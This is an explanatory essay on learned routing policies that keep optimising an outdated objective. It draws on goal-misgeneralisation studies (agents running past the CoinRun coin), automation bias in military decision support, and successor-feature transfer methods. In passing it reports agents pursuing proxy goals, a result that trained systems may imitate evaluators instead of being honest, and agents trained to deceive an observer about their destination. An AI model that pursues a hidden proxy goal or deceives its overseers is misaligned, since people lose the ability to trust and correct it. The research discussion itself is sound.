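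Training takes a modest amount of computing, but the solved examples for a new objective would have to come from a conventional solver that already minimises exposure. A firm with such a solver could use it directly, unless it needed faster answers.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score each attempt. In a second experiment with delivery windows, Luo and colleagues used it to train POMO on ten million sampled problems. A computer can easily calculate the lengths of that many routes. To calculate their exposures, the firm would first need a risk value for every road. If observers respond to the routes, it would also need a simulated observer.

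Fine-tuning, which continues training from the old weights, can preserve what the network has learned about building sensible routes. The training curves in the farm study suggest that fine-tuning helps up to a point. Early in training, the network that minimised distance also improved on time and fuel. After about 40,000 training scenarios, distance and fuel were still falling, but time had begun to rise slightly. A firm that fine-tuned the finished network to minimise time would have to undo some of the network's later training.

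A policy that strongly favours one route can also be slow to change, because REINFORCE learns from routes the policy itself produces. Suppose a policy trained on minutes picks A 98 per cent of the time, B 1.9 per cent and C 0.1 per cent, or about once in a thousand trips. In a network that converts scores to probabilities in the standard way, the average push on C's score equals C's probability multiplied by its advantage over the policy's average reward. With the reward set to minus 100 times exposure, that push is about 0.06. For an untrained policy that picks each route a third of the time, it is 8.8, or roughly 140 times as strong. Bi and colleagues add a training term that encourages varied choices, and a firm could use a similar one to speed up the change.

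As a stopgap, the firm can sample many routes from the old policy without retraining it, calculate each route's exposure, and keep the one with the lowest. With 100 samples from the policy above, the firm has an 87 per cent chance of finding B or C, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding C. This works best when the old objective has left some variety in the policy's choices.

A company's objective may change repeatedly. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *RideSkill*, point out that a ride-sharing platform may want to maximise revenue at one time and service quality at another, as competition and regulation change. They think retraining for each change would take too much time and computation, so they design a system that takes the objective as an input.

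### When speed is worth the rigidity

Accepting a fixed objective is easiest to justify when the situation changes faster than a planner can respond. One example is the aircraft-routing comparison by Scholl and colleagues, which used RAND's own modelling software and a single group of aircraft entering enemy airspace. The researchers were not surprised that the learned plans were typically worse than those from optimisation methods, which are designed for such well-defined problems.

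They still saw a use for learned policies when a threat appears during a flight. Suppose a radar switches on, and each minute on the old course adds 0.05 to an aircraft's exposure. A learned policy produces a new route within seconds, with an exposure of 0.30 for the rest of the flight. An optimiser takes three minutes to find a route with an exposure of 0.20. The aircraft adds 0.15 during those three minutes, so its total is 0.35, which is higher than with the policy's route. With these numbers, the optimiser is the better choice only if it finishes in under two minutes.

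Scholl and colleagues recommend that operators act on the policy's suggestion immediately, then use the time gained to prepare a better plan by their usual methods. The researchers suggest starting with uncrewed aircraft and having operators review the plans.

However, a radar that suddenly appears is an input shift. The policy receives a new threat position, but its objective stays the same. The speed advantage doesn't help a commander who decides mid-mission that arriving on time matters more than staying hidden. That commander would need a policy trained with a different reward. Scholl and colleagues warn that people unfamiliar with the field may not recognise bad behaviour well enough to write a suitable reward function. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, an earlier RAND study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, found that reward functions could change behaviour drastically and often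 unexpectedly.

Search can also be fast. Reid, Champagne and Gaw describe Sparse A*, a search algorithm from 2000 that could replan in real time as threats moved. But Yücel, in *Karmaşık Ortamlarda Dinamik Tehdit Seviyesi Ayrımına Dayalı Jet Savaş Uçakları*, found a much weaker result for RRT*, a planner that builds paths from random samples. In simulated flights past highly changeable moving threats, its success rate dropped to 16.6 per cent, while a learned policy still coped. The advantage of a policy therefore depends heavily on which planner it is compared with.

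For the dispatcher's single trip, a policy offers almost no speed advantage because even a plain search is fast enough. A policy might save time for a van with a hundred deliveries, or for a route past many overlapping observers, where an exact search can take hours. The dispatcher would then have to weigh the time saved on each plan against the work of retraining the policy whenever the objective changes.

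## Why the failure is easy to miss

After the dispatcher stops caring about speed, the routing program's results still look good. It predicts 10 minutes for the ring road, and the van arrives in 10 minutes. The route uses real roads and legal turns, and the program returns it at once. The firm may track how often vans arrive on time, or how much longer each route takes than the fastest one. Neither figure changes, because both measure the old objective. Over 100 trips, every van would arrive on time and observers would see about 60 of them, but the log would record only the arrivals.

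A worse router would be safer in one respect. If vans got lost or arrived late, someone would check the software.

### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced a closely related failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

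This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. (A 2021 version of the work called it "objective robustness failure".) Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it with two reward functions. Let $R$ be the intended reward, here for getting the coin, and $R'$ another reward, here for reaching the right-hand end. Let $\pi^{R}$ be a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if

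$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{in the new conditions}.$$

On the training levels, no score can show which of the two goals an agent has learned. Even after the coin is moved, a single score can mislead. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. It got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, while a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50 per cent of the time by bumping into it. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes. Without this comparison, its score might suggest that it looks for the coin and often fails. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

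Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. In one maze game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

The CoinRun agents' internal reward estimates would have been a misleading guide to their goal. Each agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore assigned high value to the wall at the end. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that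 the critic rated highest.

### Fast roads that happened to be unwatched

Suppose a firm trains a routing policy on a reward that correctly counts both minutes and detections. In the training city, observers happen to watch only slow back streets, so the fastest road is nearly always the least visible one too. The policy learns to take fast roads. It is rarely detected, so the firm reasonably concludes that it has learned to avoid observers. When the observers move to the ring road, the policy still takes that road because it is fast, and drives past them.

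Such a policy is likely to learn to favor speed. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that give more frequent feedback. Travel times give far more frequent feedback than detections do.

The dispatcher's original program, by contrast, learned to minimise minutes, as its builders intended. The mismatch arose later, when the user's objective changed. In the imagined city, the objective stays the same, but the policy is wrong from the start, and the error shows when the observers move. Both programs send the van down the ring road with the same competence, so a dispatcher could not distinguish them by the route. More varied training could fix the policy that learned the wrong lesson, but the dispatcher's program needs a new reward.

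### Training that exposes the wrong goal

The simplest repair is to include situations in training where the goals conflict. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere. The amount needed varies by task, though, and a firm may not know which situations to add.

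*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to find situations where a policy has high regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's result and the best possible result in the same situation. Suppose the firm would accept 3 extra minutes to cut the chance of detection by ten percentage points. At that rate, a policy that takes the ring road has a regret of 12 minutes when the road is watched, as in the first comparison of the two roads, and zero when it isn't. If observers watch the road on 1 per cent of training trips, the average regret is about 7 seconds, which is small enough for ordinary training to leave in place. An adversary that selects the situations with the highest regret would choose the watched ring road every time, raising the average to 12 minutes.

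The paper proves a general version of both results, with rewards scaled so that each total lies between 0 and 1. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere can still meet that threshold when the goals conflict in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training situations. But a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mix of the situations open to the adversary, provided it can observe which situation it is in.

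Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested real training methods on three maze tasks. Ordinary training worked only when the goals conflicted in about 10 per cent of levels in two tasks and 1 per cent in the third. In the task of finding cheese that was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with conflicts in 1 per cent of levels, and some worked with fewer. The strongest method worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

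That version relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each level. The routing equivalent would be a planner with correct exposure figures, and a firm that had one could use its routes. When the adversary instead had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in situations where the goals conflict. If the dispatcher's formula still counts only minutes, taking a watched ring road incurs no regret, and the adversary will help train a planner that very reliably minimises travel time.

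Retraining an agent with a new reward may leave part of its old goal in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them in two stages, usually with a different target in the second. They then had every agent choose between two objects in each of 276 pairings. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued the new target's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A router might behave similarly if a firm retrained it for concealment in a district where the quiet roads are also quick. Its old preference for speed would already earn a high reward there, so it might learn little about visibility.

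Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the order of training. Such predictions would be valuable because the preferences are hard to guess. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

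Another approach is to ask a person which goal to pursue. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to collect images, without any reward information, from 50 levels with the coin moved. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, and a person chose between pictures of success at each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both goals without asking. The person's single answer supplied information that the training levels lacked, but the paper's subtitle overstates the result by describing the problem as solved. The gain over moving right was 16 points, in one game.

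A person can also check directly for the wrong goal if the policy is readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies written as decision trees. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, people could see from the tree that the agent had not learned the general task. The agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava around it. A tree that covered a whole city would be much harder to read.

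*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a more automatic approach, in which an estimator rejects unsuitable targets that the agent generates. This reduces goal misgeneralisation when the agent cannot reach the bad targets. The estimator would not reject the ring road, because it does lead to the destination.

### High confidence about the wrong question

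A system's confidence score can stay high when the system fails, so it may give no warning. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from one that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's accuracy was about 25 per cent, while its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

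This was an input shift, since the task was still to recognise missiles. Anyone with correctly labelled images could find the problem by comparing the program's error rate with its confidence. The dispatcher's program would pass that audit. If it is 90 per cent confident that the ring road is fastest, and the ring road is fastest nine times out of ten, its confidence matches its accuracy. To find the problem, an auditor would first have to decide that "fastest" was the wrong label.

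*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical military example closer to the dispatcher's. Maintenance software learns from past records to keep equipment working. In a war of attrition, commanders may decide to give some vehicles only the most basic maintenance because they expect to lose them soon. Wood and colleagues suspect that even sophisticated software might handle such a change badly.

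Suppose the software correctly predicts that a lorry's gearbox will fail within six months unless mechanics spend 40 hours on it. If the commander expects to lose the lorry within a month, most of that work is wasted, but the prediction is still correct. Mechanics who inspected the gearbox would find the predicted wear.

Wood and colleagues suggest that this could be an "out of distribution" or "concept drift" problem. "Out of distribution" fits poorly because the sensor readings may look just like last month's. Concept drift, where the right answer changes for the same input, is closer. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent records, but those would reflect the commander's decision only after mechanics had spent some time overruling the software.

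### Who has to notice

If the program's own figures can't show the change, a person has to recognise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how long the ring road will take at 5 p.m. Judgement specifies how much each outcome is worth. They count automated route planning among AI's successes at prediction, but the judgement that travel time matters came from a person.

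When people can specify the payoffs in advance, they can make one judgement and apply it to a very large number of cases. This makes automation possible, but it also separates the person who chose the objective from the person who discovers that it no longer fits. For example, an engineer at another company may have chosen the objective years before a dispatcher learns of a new requirement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by the amount of data available and the difficulty of the judgement. They expect automation to work well in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, but consider it risky where goals are clear and data are sparse. Route planning moves from the first group to the second when the dispatcher changes the goal from arriving early to staying unseen. The two goals are equally clear, but the firm has millions of travel times and hardly any records of detection.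 If the firm assessed the software only when buying it, routing would still be on its list of safe uses.

The essay recognises that data can become irrelevant when a mission's objectives change, and it makes people responsible for noticing. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that good data and clear judgement become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and that both may be lacking in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly attributes the success of commercial AI to institutional conditions that war may lack. One such condition for navigation apps has been that millions of users want roughly the same thing.

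Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, offer commanders a more practical framework that covers a system's scope, its data, and how people and the machine work together. Under scope, they warn that systems often fail in settings unlike their training data, and that operators can't always see the decline. Their examples include traffic models that began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits, which is again input shift. They also warn against using a model built for long-term investment decisions to make urgent operational ones, where the problem might be the model's purpose rather than its data.

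CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the report, recommends that commanders set criteria for using a system, train and qualify its operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and document errors and harms. The criteria should prepare forces to change the software's settings when their risk tolerance changes, which is almost exactly the dispatcher's situation. Recertification is useful only if the test changes too, because a routing team that repeats last year's test of journey times will pass even if its software ignores the risk of detection.

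These proposals depend on people who have time to think and are willing to object. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even against the evidence of one's own senses, and cite the Patriot and Aegis weapon systems as documented examples. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* adds that users under time pressure struggle to verify recommendations independently, and that the software shapes the options before a person sees them. A dispatcher who sees only routes close to the fastest may never learn that a quieter one exists.

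The pressure on staff can be considerable. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that software let 20 people in a US Army corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the volume of work was the same, each person had to handle a hundred times as much. Wood and colleagues expect that as combat speeds up, people may come to see the human as a bottleneck. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, thinks unwillingness to say no is now a bigger problem for headquarters than lack of time.

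This is a serious problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's position. They give good reasons why someone must exercise judgement, but a hurried operator may not exercise it. The CSET recommendations are less affected by this problem because commanders can set criteria and test units before the pressure begins.

Training operators to be more sceptical would probably help less with a changed objective than with ordinary errors. A sceptical dispatcher who checks whether the ring road takes 10 minutes will find that it does, and may then trust the program more. The dispatcher needs a prompt to ask whether travel time is still what matters.

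### Checks that don't rely on the old score

One such prompt is to score every route on several objectives, including ones the program does not use. The invented map from earlier, with its made-up points for visibility, gives these results:

| Route | Minutes | Minutes above the fastest | Points | Points above the least visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| High street | 11 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
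| Back road | 13 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The program's usual report contains only the first two columns, where the ring road looks perfect. Producing the other two requires one extra search and a rough visibility score for each road. Even if the back road's true score were twice the estimate, it would still be less visible than the ring road. However, this check works only if someone thinks to score visibility.

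Testers should also choose trips where the fastest route is not the least visible one. Suppose the two routes are the same on 95 per cent of trips. If a tester picks ten trips at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will show a difference. A tester who can score routes for both speed and visibility can find the other 5 per cent and use only those. A plain search for the fastest route can then serve as a comparison, like the crude program that always moved right in CoinRun. If a policy supposedly trained for concealment picks the same route as this search on nearly all of the selected trips, it is following speed, whatever its training reward was.

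A firm can also state the objective beside each answer, such as "fastest route by predicted time; visibility not considered". It should base this statement on the program's settings and on what engineers know about its training, because a learned system's own description of its goal is weaker evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system trained on feedback from a fallible evaluator may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

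People who see the same label fifty times a day will stop reading it. A better design might make dispatchers choose an objective, with no default, before any route appears. This takes a couple of seconds, so dispatchers are more likely to keep doing it on a busy morning than to review each route afterwards. It also prompts them to consider the objective before they see a plausible route to defer to.

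Finally, the firm can decide in advance when to stop using the program. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders keep every deployment reversible, and adjust or end it when conditions change in ways that affect performance. Their example is the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which can fire autonomously but does so only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. But if the firm's objective changed, a rule based on measured performance would never take effect, because the vans would keep arriving on time, so the rule has to refer to the job itself.

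Few dispatchers at a busy desk could apply the 36-second break-even point between the ring road and the back road. They could follow a simpler rule, such as not using the program when a client asks for discretion. But they would then need another way to plan the trip, and a firm that has relied on the software for years may have nobody left who knows about the back road.

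## Carrying learned knowledge over to a new objective

Retraining a policy from scratch discards what it has learned about the roads. Q-learning makes that knowledge hard to keep because each entry in its table combines what happens on a route with how much the firm minds it. If the program stored the two separately, the firm could update its preferences and keep what the program had learned about the routes.

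### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this separation at the AI company DeepMind. They write the reward for one step as

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features, which are measurable facts about the step, and $w$ is a list of weights. For a road segment, the features could be its travel time in minutes and its exposure. A firm that cares only about time has weights (−1, 0), while one that would accept 50 extra minutes to remove one unit of exposure has weights (−1, −50).

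For a given policy $\pi$, the program learns how much of each feature will accumulate from now on:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\bigl[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr].$$

These totals are the successor features. The program can learn them much as Q-learning learns values, but with a list of numbers in place of a single reward. After each segment, it moves the totals stored for that segment towards the segment's features plus the totals stored for the next segment. On route B, the last segment takes 15 minutes and has an exposure of 0.105, so its totals are (15, 0.105). The middle segment adds 15 minutes and 0.051, which gives (30, 0.157), and the first segment brings the totals at the depot to (40, 0.208).

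The value of an action under any weights is then a dot product, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$. The program multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results. These are the values at the depot for the three invented routes:

| Route | Minutes | Exposure | Value at (−1, 0) | Value at (−1, −50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.685 | −30 | −64.3 |
| B | 40 | 0.208 | −40 | −50.4 |
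| C | 60 | 0.050 | −60 | −62.5 |

The program switches from A to B when the weights change. This requires no retraining, and no van has to drive past an observer to correct an outdated entry. But it works only if the program recorded exposure during training, when exposure had a weight of zero and nobody needed the record.

The three-route example is unusually easy because the only choice is at the depot. On a real map, the totals for an action depend on what the policy does afterwards. Barreto and colleagues therefore keep a library of policies, each trained for different weights and stored with its own successor features. Given new weights, the program evaluates every policy in the library and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

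$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. The program repeats the comparison at every junction, so it can follow one policy across the river and another through the suburbs. They prove that, if the stored totals are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best policy in the library and can do better.

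### What the guarantee is worth

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new weights $w$. If $w_j$ are the weights for which the library's policies are optimal, then

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Bigr).$$

The left side is the loss from using the combined policy. On the right, $\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert$ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones in the library, so the guarantee is stronger when the new objective is close to a familiar one. The factor $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the largest feature list for any single step, and it converts a difference in weights into a difference in reward. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values of the old policies under the new weights. The factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for small losses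 accumulating over a long trip, and it grows as later rewards count for more.

This guarantee is of little use to the dispatcher. The routing examples don't discount later segments, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Even with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the factor is 20. The longest segment takes 20 minutes, and the distance from (−1, 0) to (−1, −50) is 50, so with exact values the loss is at most 20,000 minutes, while the actual loss was zero. The bound also depends on the units. If the firm multiplies every exposure by 50 and divides the weight by 50, the objective stays the same but the bound falls to about 400. The theorem is more useful as a reason to train policies for varied weights than as a forecast of how well a particular route will turn out.

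The original experiments gave more encouraging results. In one, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three kinds of object on the way. The reward for each kind changed at random every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused its old policies, which in turn earned about twice the return of plain Q-learning. The versions that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the version with perfect features.

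In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm with two joints trained on four of 12 target positions, and as it trained it also improved at reaching the other eight, which were reserved for testing. The agent never received a reward for reaching those eight, but the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the program already had a measure of progress towards each one. The equivalent for the dispatcher would be a program that had logged exposure for years while minimising minutes.

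### When exposure is not among the features

A routing firm that has only cared about speed probably has no such log. If minutes are the only feature, the depot's totals for routes A, B and C are 30, 40 and 60, and the firm has only one weight to set. It gets A if the weight is negative and C if it is positive, but never B. C is the slowest route and happens to be the quietest of the three, but on a real map a positive weight would reward driving in circles. The firm can't recover exposure by changing the weight because the stored totals never included it.

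Barreto and several of the same co-authors extended the theory to this case in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018). Their new bound adds a term, $\lVert r - r_i \rVert_{\infty}$, for the largest difference on any one step between the reward the user wants and the reward the features can express. For example, A's middle segment and B's first segment both take 10 minutes. Their rewards under the new objective should be −27.8 and −12.6, but a program that records only minutes has to give them the same reward, so it will be wrong by at least 7.6 on one of them. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, that error adds about 150 to the bound.

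The extended theorem suggests that performance should decline gradually as an objective moves away from what the features can express, which helps when the new objective resembles the old ones. The 2018 paper also shows that a designer can use the rewards of earlier tasks as features, so a firm that had trained for time, fuel and tolls could approximate a new objective as a weighted sum of those three. Fuel would probably help estimate emissions, but it would provide little information about where an observer is standing.

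A designer can avoid the problem by giving every road its own feature. The successor features then count how often the policy's routes will use each road, and the weights are the roads' costs, like a planner's edge costs. Any cost that adds up along a route fits this form, even one that nobody thought of during training. But each entry in the table needs thousands or millions of numbers instead of two. If a policy always makes the same choices, the table amounts to a stored list of routes, and the program can choose only from those routes and the combinations it can make from them.

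### Routes that the library misses

That restriction matters even when the features are complete. In the earlier invented map, the van could take the ring road through A, or go to B and continue by the high street or the back road. Suppose the library holds one policy, trained only for speed, with minutes and visibility points as its features. From B, this policy takes the high street because it is two minutes faster than the back road. The totals at the depot are therefore 10 minutes and 9 points through A, and 11 minutes and 16 points through B.

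If the firm cares only about points, the program compares 9 with 16 and takes the ring road. The back road would score 3, but reaching it requires two departures from the fast policy, one at the depot and another at B. The program evaluates only one departure at a time and assumes the van follows the fast policy afterwards. If the van started at B, the program would correctly choose the back road. Precomputed shortcuts missed the back road in the same way.

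The firm could fix this by adding a policy to the library that is trained to count each point as 0.2 minutes. From the depot, this policy still takes the ring road, which has a weighted total of 11.8 minutes against 13.6 for the back road. From B, however, it now takes the back road, at 10.4 against 11. Its stored totals for going through B are therefore 13 minutes and 3 points. When the firm asks for the fewest points, the combined policy uses those totals and takes the back road from the depot, even though the added policy would take the ring road.

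The firm could instead relearn the totals for the combined policy, which already turns correctly at B, and then improve the policy again. Each round can add another departure from the original route. But this requires further training, and the method's appeal was that it avoided that.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same dependence on the old policy. Their program kept a single set of successor features, rather than a library, and adjusted it whenever the goal moved around a 10 by 10 grid. When the goal rotated through the four corners, the program took an average of 34.5 steps to reach it, compared with 99.5 for a similar method that learned only values. But this worked because the program returned to acting almost entirely at random after each move. When the researchers fixed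 random actions at 30 per cent, the program learned the first goal but hit the 200-step limit on the others.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) identifies which policies a library needs. It shows that transfer with successor features is equivalent to a multi-objective reinforcement learning problem in which each feature is an objective and the weights are the user's preferences. If the library covers every policy that is best for some set of weights, generalised policy improvement is optimal for all weights.

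Their algorithm builds the library by training each new policy where two existing ones tie, meaning they cost the same. In the route example, each of the three routes is a policy and $k$ is again the exchange rate between minutes and exposure. The algorithm starts with the extremes, A for minutes only and C for exposure only. Both cost 62.4 at a $k$ of about 47, so it trains a policy for that value and finds B, which costs 49.8. B ties with the other two at 21 and 127. Training at those values finds nothing better, so the library is complete. In a small game about a submarine collecting treasure under a time penalty, three trained policies were enough to reconstruct all the others that the library needed.

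The guarantee covers only weighted sums, so a library can be complete by this standard and still leave out a route like D. That route is not chosen for any value of $k$, but a dispatcher with a firm detection limit may need it.

The method also assumes that only the reward changes between tasks, while actions keep the same consequences. If an observer starts waiting on B, the stored exposure of 0.208 becomes out of date at every junction from which a policy leads to B, and the program has to relearn those totals. With one feature per road, the firm could put the new exposures into the weights without relearning the totals. But the method still does not produce the random mixture of routes that the two-road game required.

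### Policies that take the objective as an input

Another approach is to train one policy across many settings of the objective and let the user choose the setting. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, 2024) applies this approach to a problem close to the dispatcher's. An agent moves towards one of two possible goals while an observer tries to guess which, so the aim is to hide the destination rather than the vehicle.

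The agent sees only nearby parts of the map. Its inputs are the distances to the real goal and the decoy, whether it has visited a place before, and how many steps remain before a deadline. It earns a bonus for misleading the observer but loses that bonus if it misses the deadline. The researchers trained it on six small grids and varied the start, the goals and the deadline between attempts. Because the deadline varied, the policy learned to use spare time for deception and to go straight to the goal when it had no time to spare.

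A user can change this balance after training by changing one number. The agent took the shortest path when it had no spare steps, and strayed further towards the decoy as the allowance rose to 30, 60 and 90 extra steps. The same policies also worked on larger grids and in a simulated forest without further training. The evidence is mostly plotted paths, some from start and goal positions that the researchers picked to show the behaviour well, so it's hard to tell how often the method fails.

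The adjustable setting controls how much a policy deceives, but not which kind of deception it uses. Fatemi and colleagues studied two kinds, heading for the decoy and staying noncommittal between the goals, and had to train a separate policy for each. They also had to write a new reward for the noncommittal kind, because a simple adaptation of the standard formula caused trouble in training. Switching from one kind to the other requires a different network, which someone must have trained in advance.

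### Policies trained before anyone chooses an objective

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to remove the need to anticipate new objectives. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that can solve any task in its environment after an initial training phase, with no further training or planning. Such agents, known as behavioural foundation models, train on records of what happened after each action, without any rewards.

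One widely used method, the forward-backward representation, starts from the same idea as one feature per road. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the quantity that it learns, the successor measure:

$$M^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}\{s_t = s\} \,\Big|\, s_0,a_0,\pi\Bigr].$$

$M^{\pi_z}$ is the expected number of visits to each state $s$ after taking action $a_0$ in state $s_0$ and then following policy $\pi_z$, with later visits counting for less. A full table of these values is too large to store. With 10,000 junctions, a single policy would need 100 million entries even if the table ignored the choice of action. The method therefore learns two shorter lists of numbers, $F$ and $B$, such that $M^{\pi_z} \approx F(s_0,a_0,z)^{\top}B(s)$. The forward list $F$ summarises where a policy leads, and the backward list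 $B$ summarises each place. With 50 numbers in each list, about a million numbers replace the 100 million entries.

The extra input $z$, called the task vector, selects one policy from a continuous family. To set it, the user assigns the new reward to a sample of states, and the program finds the $z$ whose predicted rewards $\phi(s)^{\top}z$ are closest to those labels, usually by least squares. The policy $\pi_z$ is "zero-shot" because it then needs no further training, but the user still has to supply rewards for many states. For the dispatcher, those rewards would be the exposure figures that were hard to obtain.

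The engineer no longer has to choose the features, but they can still be inadequate. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain that the chosen policy is optimal in theory if the learned features can express the reward exactly. In practice they often can't, and least squares then favours the majority of states. Suppose ten roads have identical learned features and an observer watches only one of them, so the exposure is 1 on that road and 0 on the rest. The least-squares fit gives all ten an exposure of 0.1, which makes the watched road look fairly safe and the other nine look slightly risky.

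Tu and colleagues adjust the task vector to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states, while keeping it close to the least-squares answer. The adjustment takes about a second. It can't separate roads whose features are identical, but it helps when the features differ a little. They tested it on nine simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses mazes or an arm moves objects. These are the average success rates for three kinds of learned features:

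| Learned features | Least squares | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA, a newer predictive method | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| HILP, based on distances between states | 31.1% | 39.1% |

Success rates varied widely between tasks. With forward-backward features and the adjustment, the robot succeeded 88.8 per cent of the time in one medium-sized maze, while the arm succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on a task with two cubes. Some of the low scores were due to hard tasks rather than poor transfer. Even an agent trained directly to reach goals averaged 37.7 per cent, slightly below the adjusted HILP agent.

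Adding more features did not help least squares. In one maze, its success rate fell from 74.3 per cent with 50 HILP features to 9.2 per cent with 500, while the adjusted version stayed near 80 per cent or above. A firm could therefore buy a model that represents the roads with more features and get worse routes from it, if the step that converts the new objective into a task vector works poorly.

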